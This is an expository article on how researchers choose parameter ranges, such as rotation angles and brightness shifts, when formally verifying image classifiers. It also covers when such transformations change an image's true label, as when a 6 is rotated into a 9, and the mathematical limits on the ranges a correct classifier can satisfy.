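# Choosing parameter ranges for semantic perturbation specifications, and when a transformation changes the true label

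## Semantic perturbation specifications and the meaning of the true label

A semantic perturbation specification is a formal requirement on a neural network that takes images as input. It combines an image, a kind of change (rotation, brightening, blurring) and a range of amounts for that change, and it requires the network's answer to stay the same throughout the range. Much of the interest comes from safety-critical work. For example, *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) is aimed at networks that find the runway during landing, where a slight tilt of the image should not change the result.

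We write x for an image and f for the network, so f(x) is the class the network assigns to x. A transformation T takes the image and a parameter c and returns a changed image T(x, c). For a brightness change, c is the amount added to every pixel. For a rotation, c is an angle, and T computes each pixel of the new image by finding the point of the old image that lands there and blending the values of the pixels around that point. The parameter can also be a list of numbers. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) describes the movement of a camera in front of a flat object, such as a road sign, with six numbers, three for position and three for orientation.

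With C for the parameter range and y for the true label of the unchanged image, the standard specification is:

for every c in C, f(T(x, c)) = y.

The statement concerns one image and follows the notation of Pei, Zhu and colleagues (2017) in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*. They call such a property local, and call a property global if it holds for every possible input; they too work mainly with local properties. Their version uses the network's own answer on the unchanged image as the required answer, where the standard form uses y. They also allow some slack, so that a steering angle, for instance, need only stay within a set tolerance. Both versions take the required answer from the unchanged image and apply it to every changed one, as far as the choice of C allows.

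### Proof and testing

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove such a statement mathematically. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the field's annual contest, in which each tool receives a network, a specification and a time limit. The tool may return a proof that the property holds, a counterexample (a concrete input inside the range on which the network gives a forbidden answer), or no verdict. A correct verdict of either kind earns 10 points, and an incorrect one loses 150.

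An interval of angles contains infinitely many values, so the verifier cannot check them one by one. Cohen and colleagues describe the usual solution. For every pixel, the verifier computes two straight lines that stay below and above the pixel's value across the whole interval. Together, these lines enclose all the rotated images. The verifier then carries the enclosure through the network to get a lower bound on the correct class's score and an upper bound on the score of each other class. If the lower bound exceeds every upper bound, no angle in the interval can change the answer. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the enclosure also contains images that no rotation produces, and one of those may have caused the failure. The verifier can then split the interval into smaller pieces and try again with tighter lines.

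Testing, by contrast, checks a finite number of values, so a single failure can refute the specification, but it may not be established however many tests pass. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*. If a test sweeps the angle from 0 to 90 degrees in a million steps and finds no error at 30 degrees or at 30.00009, some angle in between may still fool the network.

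Testing every distinct image is an exception, because it amounts to a proof. This is possible because stored pixels usually take whole-number values from 0 to 255, so even a continuous range of angles yields only finitely many distinct images. VeriVis, a tool by Pei and colleagues, runs the network on every distinct image that the range can produce. On average it verified the properties for about 31.7% of the test images, and it found violations in all fifteen vision systems they tried.

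A proof covers only the range in the specification. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the stated constraints by a small numerical tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers tightened this rule in 2026 because, with loosened bounds, one tool can prove the original property while another returns a counterexample to the loosened one, and both count as correct. Many verifiers also model the network in exact real arithmetic, while the running network computes with rounded numbers, so a proof may not hold exactly for the network as it runs. The verifier takes C and y as inputs and cannot check them.

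### Norm balls

Most of the verification literature uses a different set of changed images, the norm ball. Under the maximum norm, the ball of radius ε around x contains every image x′ in which no pixel differs by more than ε from its counterpart in x (‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε). Pei and colleagues write this in the same scheme as T(x, c) = x + c, where c lists a separate change for each pixel. For a 28-by-28 digit image, c has 784 free parameters, compared with one for a rotation.

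A norm ball is a poor substitute for a range of rotations. Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A small rotation that moves the edge of a white stroke across a pixel may change that pixel from 0 to 1. The smallest maximum-norm ball around the original image that contains the result then has radius 1, so it contains every possible image. Mohapatra and colleagues observe more generally that semantic changes tend to be large when measured pixel by pixel, and they measure their size by the transformation's parameters instead. Durand and colleagues point out that a ball big enough to contain the transformed images also contains so many others that the resulting bounds are too loose to prove robustness.

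Choosing a range for c is easier in practice because c has a meaning outside the computer. It is possible to find out whether a camera mount can tilt by 10 degrees, but hardly anyone could say from experience whether a system will encounter a pixel change of 0.1.

### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

Suppose a road-sign classifier is proven robust to rotations of up to 5 degrees, but the vehicle's camera can roll by up to 12 degrees. The proof is sound, but it leaves out more than half of the angles the system will meet. For this reason, Durand and colleagues argue that verification in robotics has to handle the full variety of perturbations within the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system should work.

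A range that is too wide can require the network to give a wrong answer. Suppose C runs from −180 to 180 degrees and x is a handwritten 6. The specification then requires the answer 6 for an image that most people would call a 9. If a network answers 9, the verifier reports a counterexample, and an engineer who retrains the network to remove it has taught it a mistake, if those people are right. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes the same dilemma for norm balls. For each image there is a smallest change that turns it into a member of another class. If the network is required to be robust only to changes smaller than that, it may still misclassify the image after larger changes that preserve the class. If the requirement also covers larger changes, the network has to ignore some that alter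 the class. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) shows that, at the extreme, only a classifier that gives the same answer for every input can meet the requirement.

A specification can go wrong through y, the label it expects the network to give a changed image. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) lists three possible points of comparison for the network's answer on a changed image: its answer on the original, the original's true label, and the changed image's true label. VeriVis uses the first and the standard specification uses the second. Both substitute for the third because labels for changed images are usually unavailable, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes. These substitutes are good only while the change preserves the true label, an assumption that Diochnos and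 colleagues call "truth proximity". When that assumption fails, a classifier that is right about every image can still score badly.

An image's label-preserving range is the set of parameter values at which it keeps its true label, and it differs between images. A round 0 keeps its label under any rotation but a 6 does not, so a single parameter range C for a whole dataset will not suit every image. The label-preserving range also need not be a single interval around zero. A neat 8 looks like an infinity sign when turned sideways, but it is an 8 again at 180 degrees.

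Changing the end points of C is not always enough. If cards with digits on them may arrive upside down, the range has to include a rotation of 180 degrees, but that rotation may also change the correct answer. The specification would then need to require different answers in different parts of the range.

### Three readings of the true label

All of this presupposes that the changed image has a true label, and there are at least three ways of saying what it is.

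On the source-object reading, the label belongs to the photographed object or the mark on the paper, so later processing of the image cannot change it. The MNIST-rot benchmark uses this reading. It rotates each handwritten MNIST digit by a random angle between 0 and 360 degrees, and *Rotation equivariant vector field networks* (2016) explains that the network must recover the original label whatever the rotation. On the viewer reading, the label is what people call the changed image when they see it without knowing its history. Tramèr and colleagues take this view and use a panel of human labellers as a proxy for the truth. On the task reading, the label is whichever answer lets the system do its job, which depends on how the images are produced and how the answer is used.

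A handwritten 6 turned by 180 degrees is still a 6 by its source, because someone wrote a 6, but viewers will mostly call it a 9. Some may still see a 6, since handwriting tends to leave traces of which way up it was written. *Learning Equivariant Representations* (2020) says that sixes and nines are usually indistinguishable in its rotated photographs of house numbers, unlike in handwritten digits. In a small demonstration in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO* (2023), an ordinary network classified a 6 turned by 170 degrees as a 9, while a network trained on rotated digits still gave moderate confidence to 6. That is only one image, but it suggests that the strokes carry some information about the original orientation.

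Under the task reading, the true label depends on the task. If sheets sometimes go into a scanner upside down, the correct answer is 6, because turning the sheet does not change the number the writer wrote. If the sheets are always upright, the correct answer is 9, because an image of this shape comes from someone who wrote a slightly odd 9. If the digit is on a loose tile that can land either way up, the image may not show which digit is correct, and a careful system should decline to answer. For the tile, the label is therefore 6 according to the source, 9 according to most viewers and undecided according to the task.

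Whether a parameter range can be too wide depends on what determines the true label. If the source object determines it, rotation never changes the label, and proving that the classifier still outputs 6 over the full circle is a good result. If viewers determine it, the range for a 6 has to end somewhere short of 180 degrees, where they see a 9, and the same proof shows that the classifier mislabels some of the rotated images.

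### Labels that switch and labels that disappear

The rotated 6 switches from one class to another, but a transformation can also leave an image with no recognisable class. Brightening a photograph far enough turns every pixel white. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, by Hu, Salay and colleagues, gives the example of visual noise, which past a certain amount prevents a person from detecting the object. Tramèr and colleagues include this distinction in their definitions. Their labelling rule returns either a class or a "garbage class" for images that nobody can label, and their definition of the smallest class-changing perturbation excludes changes that only lead to the garbage class.

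The two cases call for different remedies. When a label has switched, another class on the list is correct and the specification rules it out. When a label has disappeared, no class on the list is correct, and a network that must choose one can only guess. The specification then requires the guess to coincide with y. By the source-object reading even this is in order, because the stop sign was a stop sign before the frame went white, and here that reading looks weakest: it sets a requirement that the image no longer contains the information to meet. (A stop sign and a speed-limit sign can end up as the same white frame, and no network can return both labels for it.)

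Whether a transformation changes the true label sometimes depends on who is reading the image. *Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals* (2021) mentions that a 1 turned on its side becomes the Chinese character for one. A reader of Chinese would still see the number one, while someone who knows only the digits 0 to 9 would see a dash.

### Invariance and equivariance

The standard specification requires invariance, where the output stays the same when the input changes. Equivariance is a broader notion, where the output changes in a known way. *Exploiting Cyclic Symmetry in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) defines a function f as equivariant to a class of transformations if every transformation T of the input has a corresponding transformation T′ of the output such that f(Tx) = T′f(x) for all x. Invariance is the special case in which T′ leaves the output unchanged.

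One network may need some outputs to be invariant and others to be equivariant. Hu and colleagues define a robustness requirement as a transformation, a parameter range, and a choice of invariance or equivariance for each output. Their example is an object detector, which returns a class and a bounding box for each object it finds. If an object shifts to the left, its box must shift by the corresponding amount, the class and the size of the box must stay the same, and no detection may appear or vanish. If the transformation only adds noise, every output should stay the same.

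Designers can also build such properties into a network's structure. According to *RECON* (2025), networks that are equivariant to every rotation map a 6 and a 9 to equivalent internal representations, which makes the two digits hard to tell apart in later stages. This has much the same effect as a specification with C set to the full circle, but the range is easy to overlook because nobody has to write it down.

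The 6 and the 9 could instead be handled with an equivariant requirement, in which the correct answer changes with the rotation. If the true label is the digit a viewer would read, a half-turn should swap the answers 6 and 9 and leave 0, 1 and 8 unchanged. A 4 doesn't become another digit after a half-turn, so its requirement must either stop at a smaller angle or allow the network to abstain.

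## Ranges used in published verification studies and the reasons given

In published verification studies, most of the numbers used for C come from an earlier paper or depend on what the software can handle, and some are given without a reason. The clearest reason that concerns the true label is that the changed images still look like ordinary ones, which the researchers judged for themselves.

### Small enough to look the same

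Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, searched for rotations and shifts that make image classifiers fail. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels for MNIST digits and CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 24 pixels for ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Their grid search tested 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, or 775 combinations per image, so it did not prove that a classifier is correct across the whole range.

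Engstrom and colleagues kept the changes small "to maintain the visual similarity of images to the natural ones". This fits the viewer reading of the true label, since people will presumably give the same name to an image that looks the same. But they also write that defining visual similarity rigorously would require a formal account of human perception, which they consider extraordinarily difficult. The 30-degree limit is therefore a judgement, and they apply it to three datasets with very different content. A ship tilted by 30 degrees is still obviously a ship, but some slanted 1s and 7s may not keep their label when rotated that far.

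One of Engstrom and colleagues' defences also takes the classifier outside the range. It classifies several copies of the incoming image, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees, and returns the most common answer. They note that if an attacker has already turned the image by 30 degrees, some copies may be rotated by as much as 45 degrees. The defence then relies on the classifier's answers at angles that the similarity argument did not cover.

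### VeriVis and the number of images to check

Pei and colleagues used ranges with VeriVis that vary widely between transformations. Brightness may change by up to 100 in either direction on a scale of 0 to 255, and contrast may be as low as half or as high as double the original. Rotation is limited to 2 degrees in either direction, and scaling to 1%. They give no reasons for these ranges.

Rotation, scaling and shearing have the narrowest ranges in the study, possibly because VeriVis runs the network on every distinct image a range produces. For an image 224 pixels wide, these three transformations produce the most images. The rotation range requires 95,496 runs, while the brightness range requires 200. At the listed speed of the VGG-16 network, about 0.1 seconds per image, checking all the rotations of one photograph would take about 2.7 hours without batching.

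Pei and colleagues say they tested commercial image-recognition services only on properties with relatively few values to check because each query cost $0.001 and took up to about a second. Checking one photograph across the 2-degree rotation range would have cost about $95.

They also left reflection out of the tests on self-driving networks because mirrored roads are unrealistic. They kept it for the other classifiers, including "central" reflection, which flips the image along both axes and is therefore the same as a 180-degree rotation. The study thus required the answer to stay the same after a 180-degree rotation, although its rotation property only covered angles up to 2 degrees.

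### Ranges taken from earlier papers

Many of the ranges used in later studies come from DeepG, a verifier that Balunović and colleagues published in 2019. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) took two test cases from DeepG so that they could compare results: a 30-degree rotation of MNIST digits, and a 2-degree rotation combined with a 2% shear (a sideways slant) of CIFAR10 photographs. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023), which introduces the GCERT tool, follows DeepG's settings for rotation and translation. Cohen and colleagues (2026) also used 30 degrees for MNIST. They tested networks from DeepG and from *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a way to train networks for this kind of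 verification, and they adopted the earlier evaluation protocols to make their results directly comparable.

That is a sound reason in a paper about verifiers. If two tools are tested on the same networks, images and angles, the one that proves more cases in less time is better, whether or not anyone needs 30 degrees. But the reason doesn't justify putting 30 degrees in the requirements for a cheque reader.

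Reuse can also change the range by accident. Batten and colleagues describe the MNIST case as ten problems of 3 degrees each, which cover 30 degrees. Cohen and colleagues run it from −30 to 30 degrees in ten pieces of 6 degrees, which is twice the range, and compare their results with those of Batten and colleagues. One of the two descriptions is probably loosely worded, but someone copying "30 degrees" into a specification would need to know which.

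Cohen and colleagues list a scaling range from −2 to 2 without a unit. These values can't be scale factors, because the range includes 0 and their formula divides by the factor. They are probably percentages, the unit Batten and colleagues give for shear. If so, the image shrinks or grows by at most 2%.

Batten and colleagues also tested three networks from the first VNN-COMP with ranges they chose themselves. The rotation range was 5 degrees for a two-layer network, 10 for a convolutional one and 15 for a six-layer one. They say the two-layer network has the smallest range because it is the least robust of the three. This is convenient for comparing two kinds of bounds, since a test that every image fails would show no difference between them. It would be a mistake in a specification, because weaker networks would then have to meet a lower standard.

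| Study | Dataset | Transformation | Range | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR10, ImageNet | Rotation; translation | Up to 30°; about 10% of image size | Images still look natural |
| Pei and colleagues | ImageNet, driving images | Rotation; brightness; contrast; scaling | ±2°; ±100 out of 255; ×0.5 to ×2; ×0.99 to ×1.01 | None beside the ranges |
| Mohapatra and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR10, German traffic signs | Rotation; hue, saturation and lightness | None fixed in advance | They report the largest range they can certify |
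| *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* | MNIST | Rotation; translation | DeepG's settings | Precedent |
| Batten and colleagues, cases from DeepG | MNIST; CIFAR10 | Rotation; rotation with shear | 30°; 2° with 2% | Comparison with DeepG |
| Batten and colleagues, own cases | MNIST | Rotation | 5°, 10° or 15°, by network | Smallest range for the least robust network |
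| Cohen and colleagues, on networks from DeepG and Yang and colleagues | MNIST; CIFAR10; Tiny ImageNet | Rotation | ±30°; ±10°; ±5° | Comparison with earlier work |
| Durand and colleagues, worked example | A traffic sign | Camera turning sideways | 0° to 10° | None for the number; the general aim is to cover the operational design domain |

### Training augmentation

In these studies, the test influenced the choice of training augmentation, the changed copies of images added to the training data. Engstrom and colleagues trained some networks on random rotations of up to 40 degrees, deliberately wider than the 30 degrees of the test. Mohapatra and colleagues trained some of theirs on images changed by the transformation under test. Augmentation could also be a natural source of verification ranges. For example, developers who already train a network on digits rotated by up to 15 degrees could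 verify it over that range.

Yang and colleagues train the network on the range they want to certify. At each step they draw a random angle from that range, compute the worst scores the network could give anywhere in a small interval around it, and adjust the network to improve those scores. A network trained this way for 30 degrees should do well at 30 degrees, so its high certification rate is no evidence that 30 was the right number. A range taken from someone's existing augmentation would have a similar weakness, because it is only as good as the developers' reason for choosing it, if they had one.

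### Why the verifier limits the range

The remaining reason for choosing a range is that the verifier can finish checking it. As an image rotates, all its pixel values change together and trace a curve in a space with one dimension per pixel. The verifier bounds each pixel's values with straight lines above and below, and these bounds enclose more than the curve.

As an image rotates from 0 to 10 degrees, a thin white stroke might sweep across one pixel, so that the pixel's value rises evenly from 0 (black) to 1 (white) at 5 degrees and falls evenly back to 0 at 10. A straight line that bounds this curve from above must be at least 1 at 5 degrees, while one that bounds it from below must be at most 0 at both ends and therefore also in the middle. At 5 degrees the enclosure between these lines allows every value from 0 to 1, although the rotation produces only 1. Other pixels have similar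 gaps between their bounds, and each can take any value within its own gap regardless of its neighbours. The enclosure therefore includes images in which the stroke is broken, smeared or missing.

If the verifier splits the interval at 5 degrees, each half of the curve is a straight line, and the bounds can follow it exactly. Real pixels have more complicated curves, so splitting usually narrows the gap without closing it. A curve is likely to have more bends over a wider interval, and the enclosure then admits more images that no rotation produces.

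Cohen and colleagues describe how DeepG finds its lines. For the lower line, it first computes the pixel's value at a sample of angles and fits a line that stays below all of them, with the smallest possible average gap. Such a line may still cut through the curve between two samples. DeepG therefore computes a number L, a limit on how fast the gap between line and curve can change per degree. It then divides the interval into pieces of width w and measures the gap at the middle of each. No angle lies further than w/2 from the middle of its piece, so the gap anywhere satisfies

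gap ≥ (smallest gap at any midpoint) − L·w/2.

If the right-hand side is negative, DeepG lowers the line by that amount, which puts it below the whole curve. Keeping the correction L·w/2 below a chosen ε on an interval of width W requires at least L·W/(2ε) pieces, so even placing one line takes more work as the interval gets wider.

Precise linear bounds do not remove the problem. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if a verifier based on such bounds certifies a set of images in one pass, the same answer also holds for every pixel-by-pixel weighted average of those images. They point out that averages of rotated images can include images of another class. For example, averaging a 1 over many angles produces a blur shaped like a bow tie. If the network gives any of these averages a different answer, the one-pass proof fails, even if the network classifies every real rotation correctly.

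### Splitting and its cost

Splitting the range restores precision, but the verifier has to run on every piece. Cohen and colleagues measured both effects with DeepG on 100 MNIST digits and a range of −30 to 30 degrees. DeepG certified 86% of the digits with 6-degree pieces, taking about 48 seconds per digit, and 98% with 1-degree pieces, taking about 211 seconds per digit.

A verifier with looser bounds must split the range into far more pieces. The fast verifier of Yang and colleagues gives each pixel a fixed minimum and maximum on each piece, with no slope, which suits graphics processors well. Cohen and colleagues ran it on a CIFAR10 network trained for this method, using pieces of 0.0002 degrees, or 100,000 pieces for a range of −10 to 10 degrees. It certified about 63% of the photographs at roughly one second each. On a CIFAR10 network without that training, it certified 23% with pieces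 of 0.00002 degrees. Making the pieces ten times smaller raised the time per photograph from 44 to 443 seconds and left the rate at 23%.

Each added parameter multiplies the number of combinations to verify. If an engineer divides the range of each of the six numbers that describe a camera's movement into ten pieces, there are a million combinations. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) deals with a case of this kind, in which several transformations can affect several objects in the same image.

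Batten and colleagues avoid some of the splitting by using two lines for each bound. The upper bound is the lower of its two lines, and the lower bound is the higher of its two, so the verifier can treat the whole interval in one call. For the white stroke above, the upper bound could follow the curve exactly but the lower bound would stay at 0, so the average gap would fall by half. The share of certified digits rose from 20% to 48% for the convolutional network with a 10-degree rotation, but only from 0 to 2% for the six-layer network at 15 degrees. In the latter case, the verifier found counterexamples for another 32% of digits and left the remaining two thirds undecided within the limit of 30 minutes per digit.

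Their results suggest that a loose enclosure can also produce false alarms. For shearing and the two-layer network, the straight bounds yielded a counterexample for 80% of the digits, while the tighter bounds yielded one for 74% and a proof for the other 26%. Tighter bounds can't remove a real counterexample. If both runs used the same 50 digits, three of the failures reported with the straight bounds probably came from images inside the enclosure that no shear produces.

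Camera movements can have a hard limit as well. In the formula of Durand and colleagues for a camera that turns sideways by an angle ψ, the position of each pixel in the original image is a fraction whose denominator is

f·cos ψ − (u − x_c)·sin ψ,

where f is the focal length in pixels and u − x_c is the pixel's horizontal distance from the centre of the image. Near an angle where the denominator reaches zero, the position changes without limit, so no valid L exists. With a 90-degree field of view, this happens at 45 degrees for a pixel at the edge of the image. A range that includes such an angle needs a different treatment, however much computing time is available.

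The tool TSS uses randomised smoothing, which certifies a smoothed version of the network. The smoothed version combines the original network's outputs on many randomly changed copies of an image, which can take up to 10,000 runs per image, according to Yang and colleagues. Randomised smoothing scales to larger datasets, but there is some chance that it will certify a range as safe when it isn't. Yang and colleagues consider that potentially inadequate for uses such as autonomous driving.

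### What later tools achieve

The older certification rates were limited more by the tools of their time than by the networks. Super-DeepG, the tool of Cohen and colleagues, certifies the same 98% of MNIST digits for rotations between −30 and 30 degrees in 0.40 seconds each, compared with 211 seconds for DeepG. Super-DeepG ran on a GPU and DeepG on a CPU, and DeepG was slower here than in its original paper. The network classified only 98% of the digits correctly before any rotation, so Super-DeepG certified every digit it could have.

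For MNIST, the wish to compare results now explains the 30-degree limit better than computing time does, since verification takes only 0.40 seconds per digit and researchers could easily try 45 or 90 degrees. A better verifier can now improve only on speed on this benchmark, and a proof for a 6 or a 9 still provides little information about where the digit's label-preserving range ends.

Computing time and precision still matter for harder images. On CIFAR10, the network classified 74% of the photographs correctly, and Super-DeepG certified 65% of the photographs for rotations between −10 and 10 degrees, in as little as 1.9 seconds each. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used a network from VNN-COMP 2024 that had no special training for rotation. They certified 18% of the photographs for rotations of up to 5 degrees either way, splitting the range into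 pieces of 0.02 degrees and taking 3.7 seconds per photograph.

The competition supplied only the networks for these experiments. Cohen and colleagues added the rotations to their networks, as Batten and colleagues had done with the networks from the first competition. Durand and colleagues tested VNN-COMP networks against camera movements and found systematic weaknesses in some of them. A network's inclusion in an established benchmark therefore does not justify the range of rotations that someone later applies to it.

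### Reporting the largest certified range

A study can avoid choosing a range by reporting the largest one it can certify. Mohapatra and colleagues do this with their tool, Semantify-NN. For each image, they look for the largest δ such that the verifier can certify every change up to δ, then report the average. They also search a grid of parameter values for changes that fool the network. The smallest such change is an upper limit on what any verifier could certify, so the network's real limit for that image lies between the certified δ and this upper limit.

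For a simple MNIST network, the average certified rotation was 0.627 degrees without splitting and 46.24 degrees with fine splitting, while the grid search found errors at 51.42 degrees on average. For a network that reads German traffic signs, splitting raised the certified average from 0.041 to 31.53 degrees, close to the search result of 33.43. The gap remained much larger for a convolutional CIFAR10 network, with a certified average of 10.65 degrees and a search result of 30.81.

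These averages are more informative than a pass or fail at 30 degrees. For traffic signs the two are nearly equal, so a better verifier could extend the verified range only slightly, and any real improvement would have to come from the network. On CIFAR10 it is unclear how much of the 20-degree difference is due to the network and how much to the verifier. The reported range also depends strongly on the method. On MNIST it grew more than seventyfold for the same network when the method changed.

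The averages from Mohapatra and colleagues may overstate the range that is safe against every wrong class, because they used random targeted attacks, in which the attacker tries to produce one randomly chosen wrong class. An average also doesn't show the range for the least robust images. Some traffic signs could fail at 5 degrees even though the mean is 31.53 degrees, and a vehicle would encounter those signs too. GCERT likewise reports the average of the largest rotation, translation and scaling at which the network keeps its prediction.

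Reporting the largest certified range does not establish how large a range is enough. The engineer still needs to compare it with a number from outside the verifier, such as one derived from the operating conditions.

A larger certified range is not always better, because a verifier proves only that a network's answer stays constant, and that answer may be wrong. For example, *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses DeepG to prove that adversarial images keep misleading a network throughout a range of geometric changes. For correctly classified images, the problem arises when the transformation changes the true label. If a network's certified range for a handwritten 6 extends to 180 degrees of rotation, it raises the average certified range, but a viewer would read the digit as a 9 near 180 degrees, so the network is provably wrong in the last part of that range.

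## Mathematical limits on the range a correct classifier can satisfy

Some parameter ranges are too wide for any classifier to satisfy, no matter how much training or computing time it gets. The limit comes from the labels of the test images, so an engineer can sometimes calculate it before building a network.

### Ranges that overlap

Suppose two test images have different labels, and the second is the first rotated by an angle φ of at most 180 degrees. The specification allows rotations of up to θ in either direction around each image. If θ is at least φ/2, the first image may turn forward by φ/2 and the second may turn back by φ/2. Both turns end at the same image, halfway between the two, and the specification requires both labels for it. A classifier gives only one answer per image, so the two requirements are compatible only if

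θ < φ/2.

Below this limit, no image lies in both ranges. A classifier that gave every rotated image the label of its original test image would then satisfy the specification, although training may not produce such a classifier.

For an idealised 9 that is exactly a 6 turned upside down, φ is 180 degrees, so θ must stay below 90 degrees. Natural handwriting lowers this limit. If people tilt both digits by up to 15 degrees in either direction, a 6 and a 9 may be only 150 degrees apart, so θ must stay below 75 degrees. Many studies use ±30 degrees for MNIST, which is well within this limit. These two digits would conflict at 30 degrees only if people tilted them by up to 60 degrees.

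An asymmetric range doesn't help, because if the specification allows a degrees one way and b degrees the other, the ranges for the two classes still meet once a + b reaches φ. Giving each class its own symmetric range helps, because only the sum of the two limits must stay below φ. A 6 could have a range of ±120 degrees if the range for a 9 stayed below ±60.

On a pixel grid, the two halfway images are usually only approximately equal. A quarter turn of a square image moves each pixel exactly onto another pixel's position, but most other angles require blending neighbouring pixel values, and the result depends on the starting image. For the idealised 6 and 9, the conflict at 90 degrees is exact because it involves only quarter and half turns. For the tilted digits at 75 degrees, a classifier could in principle tell the two halfway images apart by their slightly different blending, but it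 would then have to give different answers for two nearly identical images. If the specification also allows pixel changes around each rotated image that are small but large enough to cover this difference, the conflict is exact again.

A similar limit applies to norm balls. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that if a classifier gives two images different labels and is robust within distance ε of each, the images are more than 2ε apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves a converse, that if the classes are far enough apart for a given radius, some classifier is both accurate and robust at that radius.

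### Satisfiable ranges with wrong labels

A range below the overlap limit is free of contradictions, but it may still contain wrongly labelled images. With θ at 89 degrees, the specification requires a network to classify a 6 lying on its side as a 6. A network can meet this requirement even if people would not call that image a 6.

Brightness is a more extreme example. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the software sets anything above 1 to 1. No correct classifier can satisfy a range that includes adding 1 to every pixel, because that turns images with different labels into the same white frame. Adding 0.99 to a white digit on a black background leaves the strokes at 1 and the background at 0.99. In exact arithmetic a classifier can still tell the digits apart, so the overlap limit permits a range up to 0.99, even though hardly anyone could read images brightened that much.

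The limit also depends on which images are in the test set. A set that contains only sixes allows the full circle, because a classifier that always answers 6 meets the specification. Adding images can only lower the limit. The overlap limit can therefore rule a range out, but it can't justify one. (Tramèr and colleagues prove a related result for distance measures: finding one that fits the true labels perfectly is as hard as the classification task itself.)

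### Requirements on every possible image

The specifications so far are local, each tied to one given image. A network that passes around 10,000 test images may still fail around the next one it meets. A global specification makes the demand around every possible image:

for every image x and every c in C, f(T(x, c)) = f(x).

Most possible images have no known label, so the network's own answer replaces y. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) treats the resulting requirement as a property of pairs of inputs. A counterexample is two nearby inputs that receive different answers.

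The global version can fail where the local one succeeds. With C set to ±30 degrees, the specification applies to a 6 and also to the same 6 after it has turned by 30 degrees, since that is a possible image too. The network must therefore give the same answer at 0 and 30 degrees, at 30 and 60, and so on. After six steps the image is at 180 degrees, and the idealised 6 and 9 must share a label. A narrower range only lengthens the chain. At 2 degrees it takes 90 steps, and no range above zero avoids the problem. (On a pixel grid each step blurs the image a little, so the chain ends at a slightly smudged 9. With ±90 degrees, two quarter turns complete it exactly.)

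The consequences are worse for brightness. Pei and colleagues used a range of ±100 out of 255 in VeriVis, and three increases of 100 turn any image white. If a classifier had to keep its label within that range for every possible image, it would have to give every image the same label as the white one.

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) states that no non-trivial classifier satisfies global robustness for any non-trivial perturbation, because some inputs always lie close to a decision boundary, where the network's answer switches. Leino and colleagues make the same point about norm balls, and *Global Robustness Verification Networks* (2020) raises it against an earlier definition. The claim holds for norm balls and brightness. It seems slightly too strong for rotation, at least if we ignore the pixel grid, because a classifier that used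 only the total amount of ink would give the same answer after any rotation and could still sort images into several classes. However, it couldn't tell a 6 from a 9 of the same shape, so it wouldn't work as a digit reader.

### Restricting the images

The first way to break the chain is to apply the requirement only to images the system might receive. If the requirement covers digits tilted by up to 15 degrees, it doesn't apply to further rotations of a 6 that has already turned to 45 degrees. The overlap limit of 75 degrees still applies, but the chain no longer reaches the 9.

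This requires a formal description of the meaningful images. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen consider such a description generally unavailable, so their method covers every input, including noise. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the meaningful inputs with probabilistic programs, which generate random examples according to written rules. The resulting guarantee is statistical, and it can be no better than the rules. If the rules for digits allow every angle, the chain is complete again.

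*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) uses a simpler restriction, a box with a lower and an upper bound for each input value. The straight line between any two images in the box stays inside it, so a chain of small pixel changes can still connect any 6 in the box to any 9 in the box.

Some global definitions avoid the contradiction by limiting how much the network's scores can change. If two inputs differ by at most ε, their scores must differ by at most δ. Over six steps, the scores can then change by up to 6δ, which may be enough to turn the answer from 6 to 9. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that such a limit does not establish whether a given perturbation changes the class.

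### Letting the network abstain

Leino and colleagues add an extra answer, ⊥, which the network gives when it declines to classify an image. Their definition requires that no two images within distance ε of each other receive different ordinary classes. A pair passes if either image receives ⊥.

The same argument applies to rotation. Suppose a network outputs 6 near 0 degrees and 9 near 180, and the definition covers rotations of up to 30 degrees. On each side of the circle, the network must abstain over a band at least 30 degrees wide, for example from 75 to 105 degrees, so it abstains over at least 60 of the 360 degrees in total.

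Leino and colleagues build networks that meet the definition by construction, though only for norm balls. For each class they compute a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how fast that class's score can change as the image changes. The network multiplies these bounds by the allowed distance to check whether another class's score could exceed that of the predicted class, and outputs ⊥ if it could. A network that always outputs ⊥ also meets the definition, so the useful measure is the share of test images that the network classifies both correctly and robustly. Leino and colleagues reached 63% on MNIST at a Euclidean radius of 1.58.

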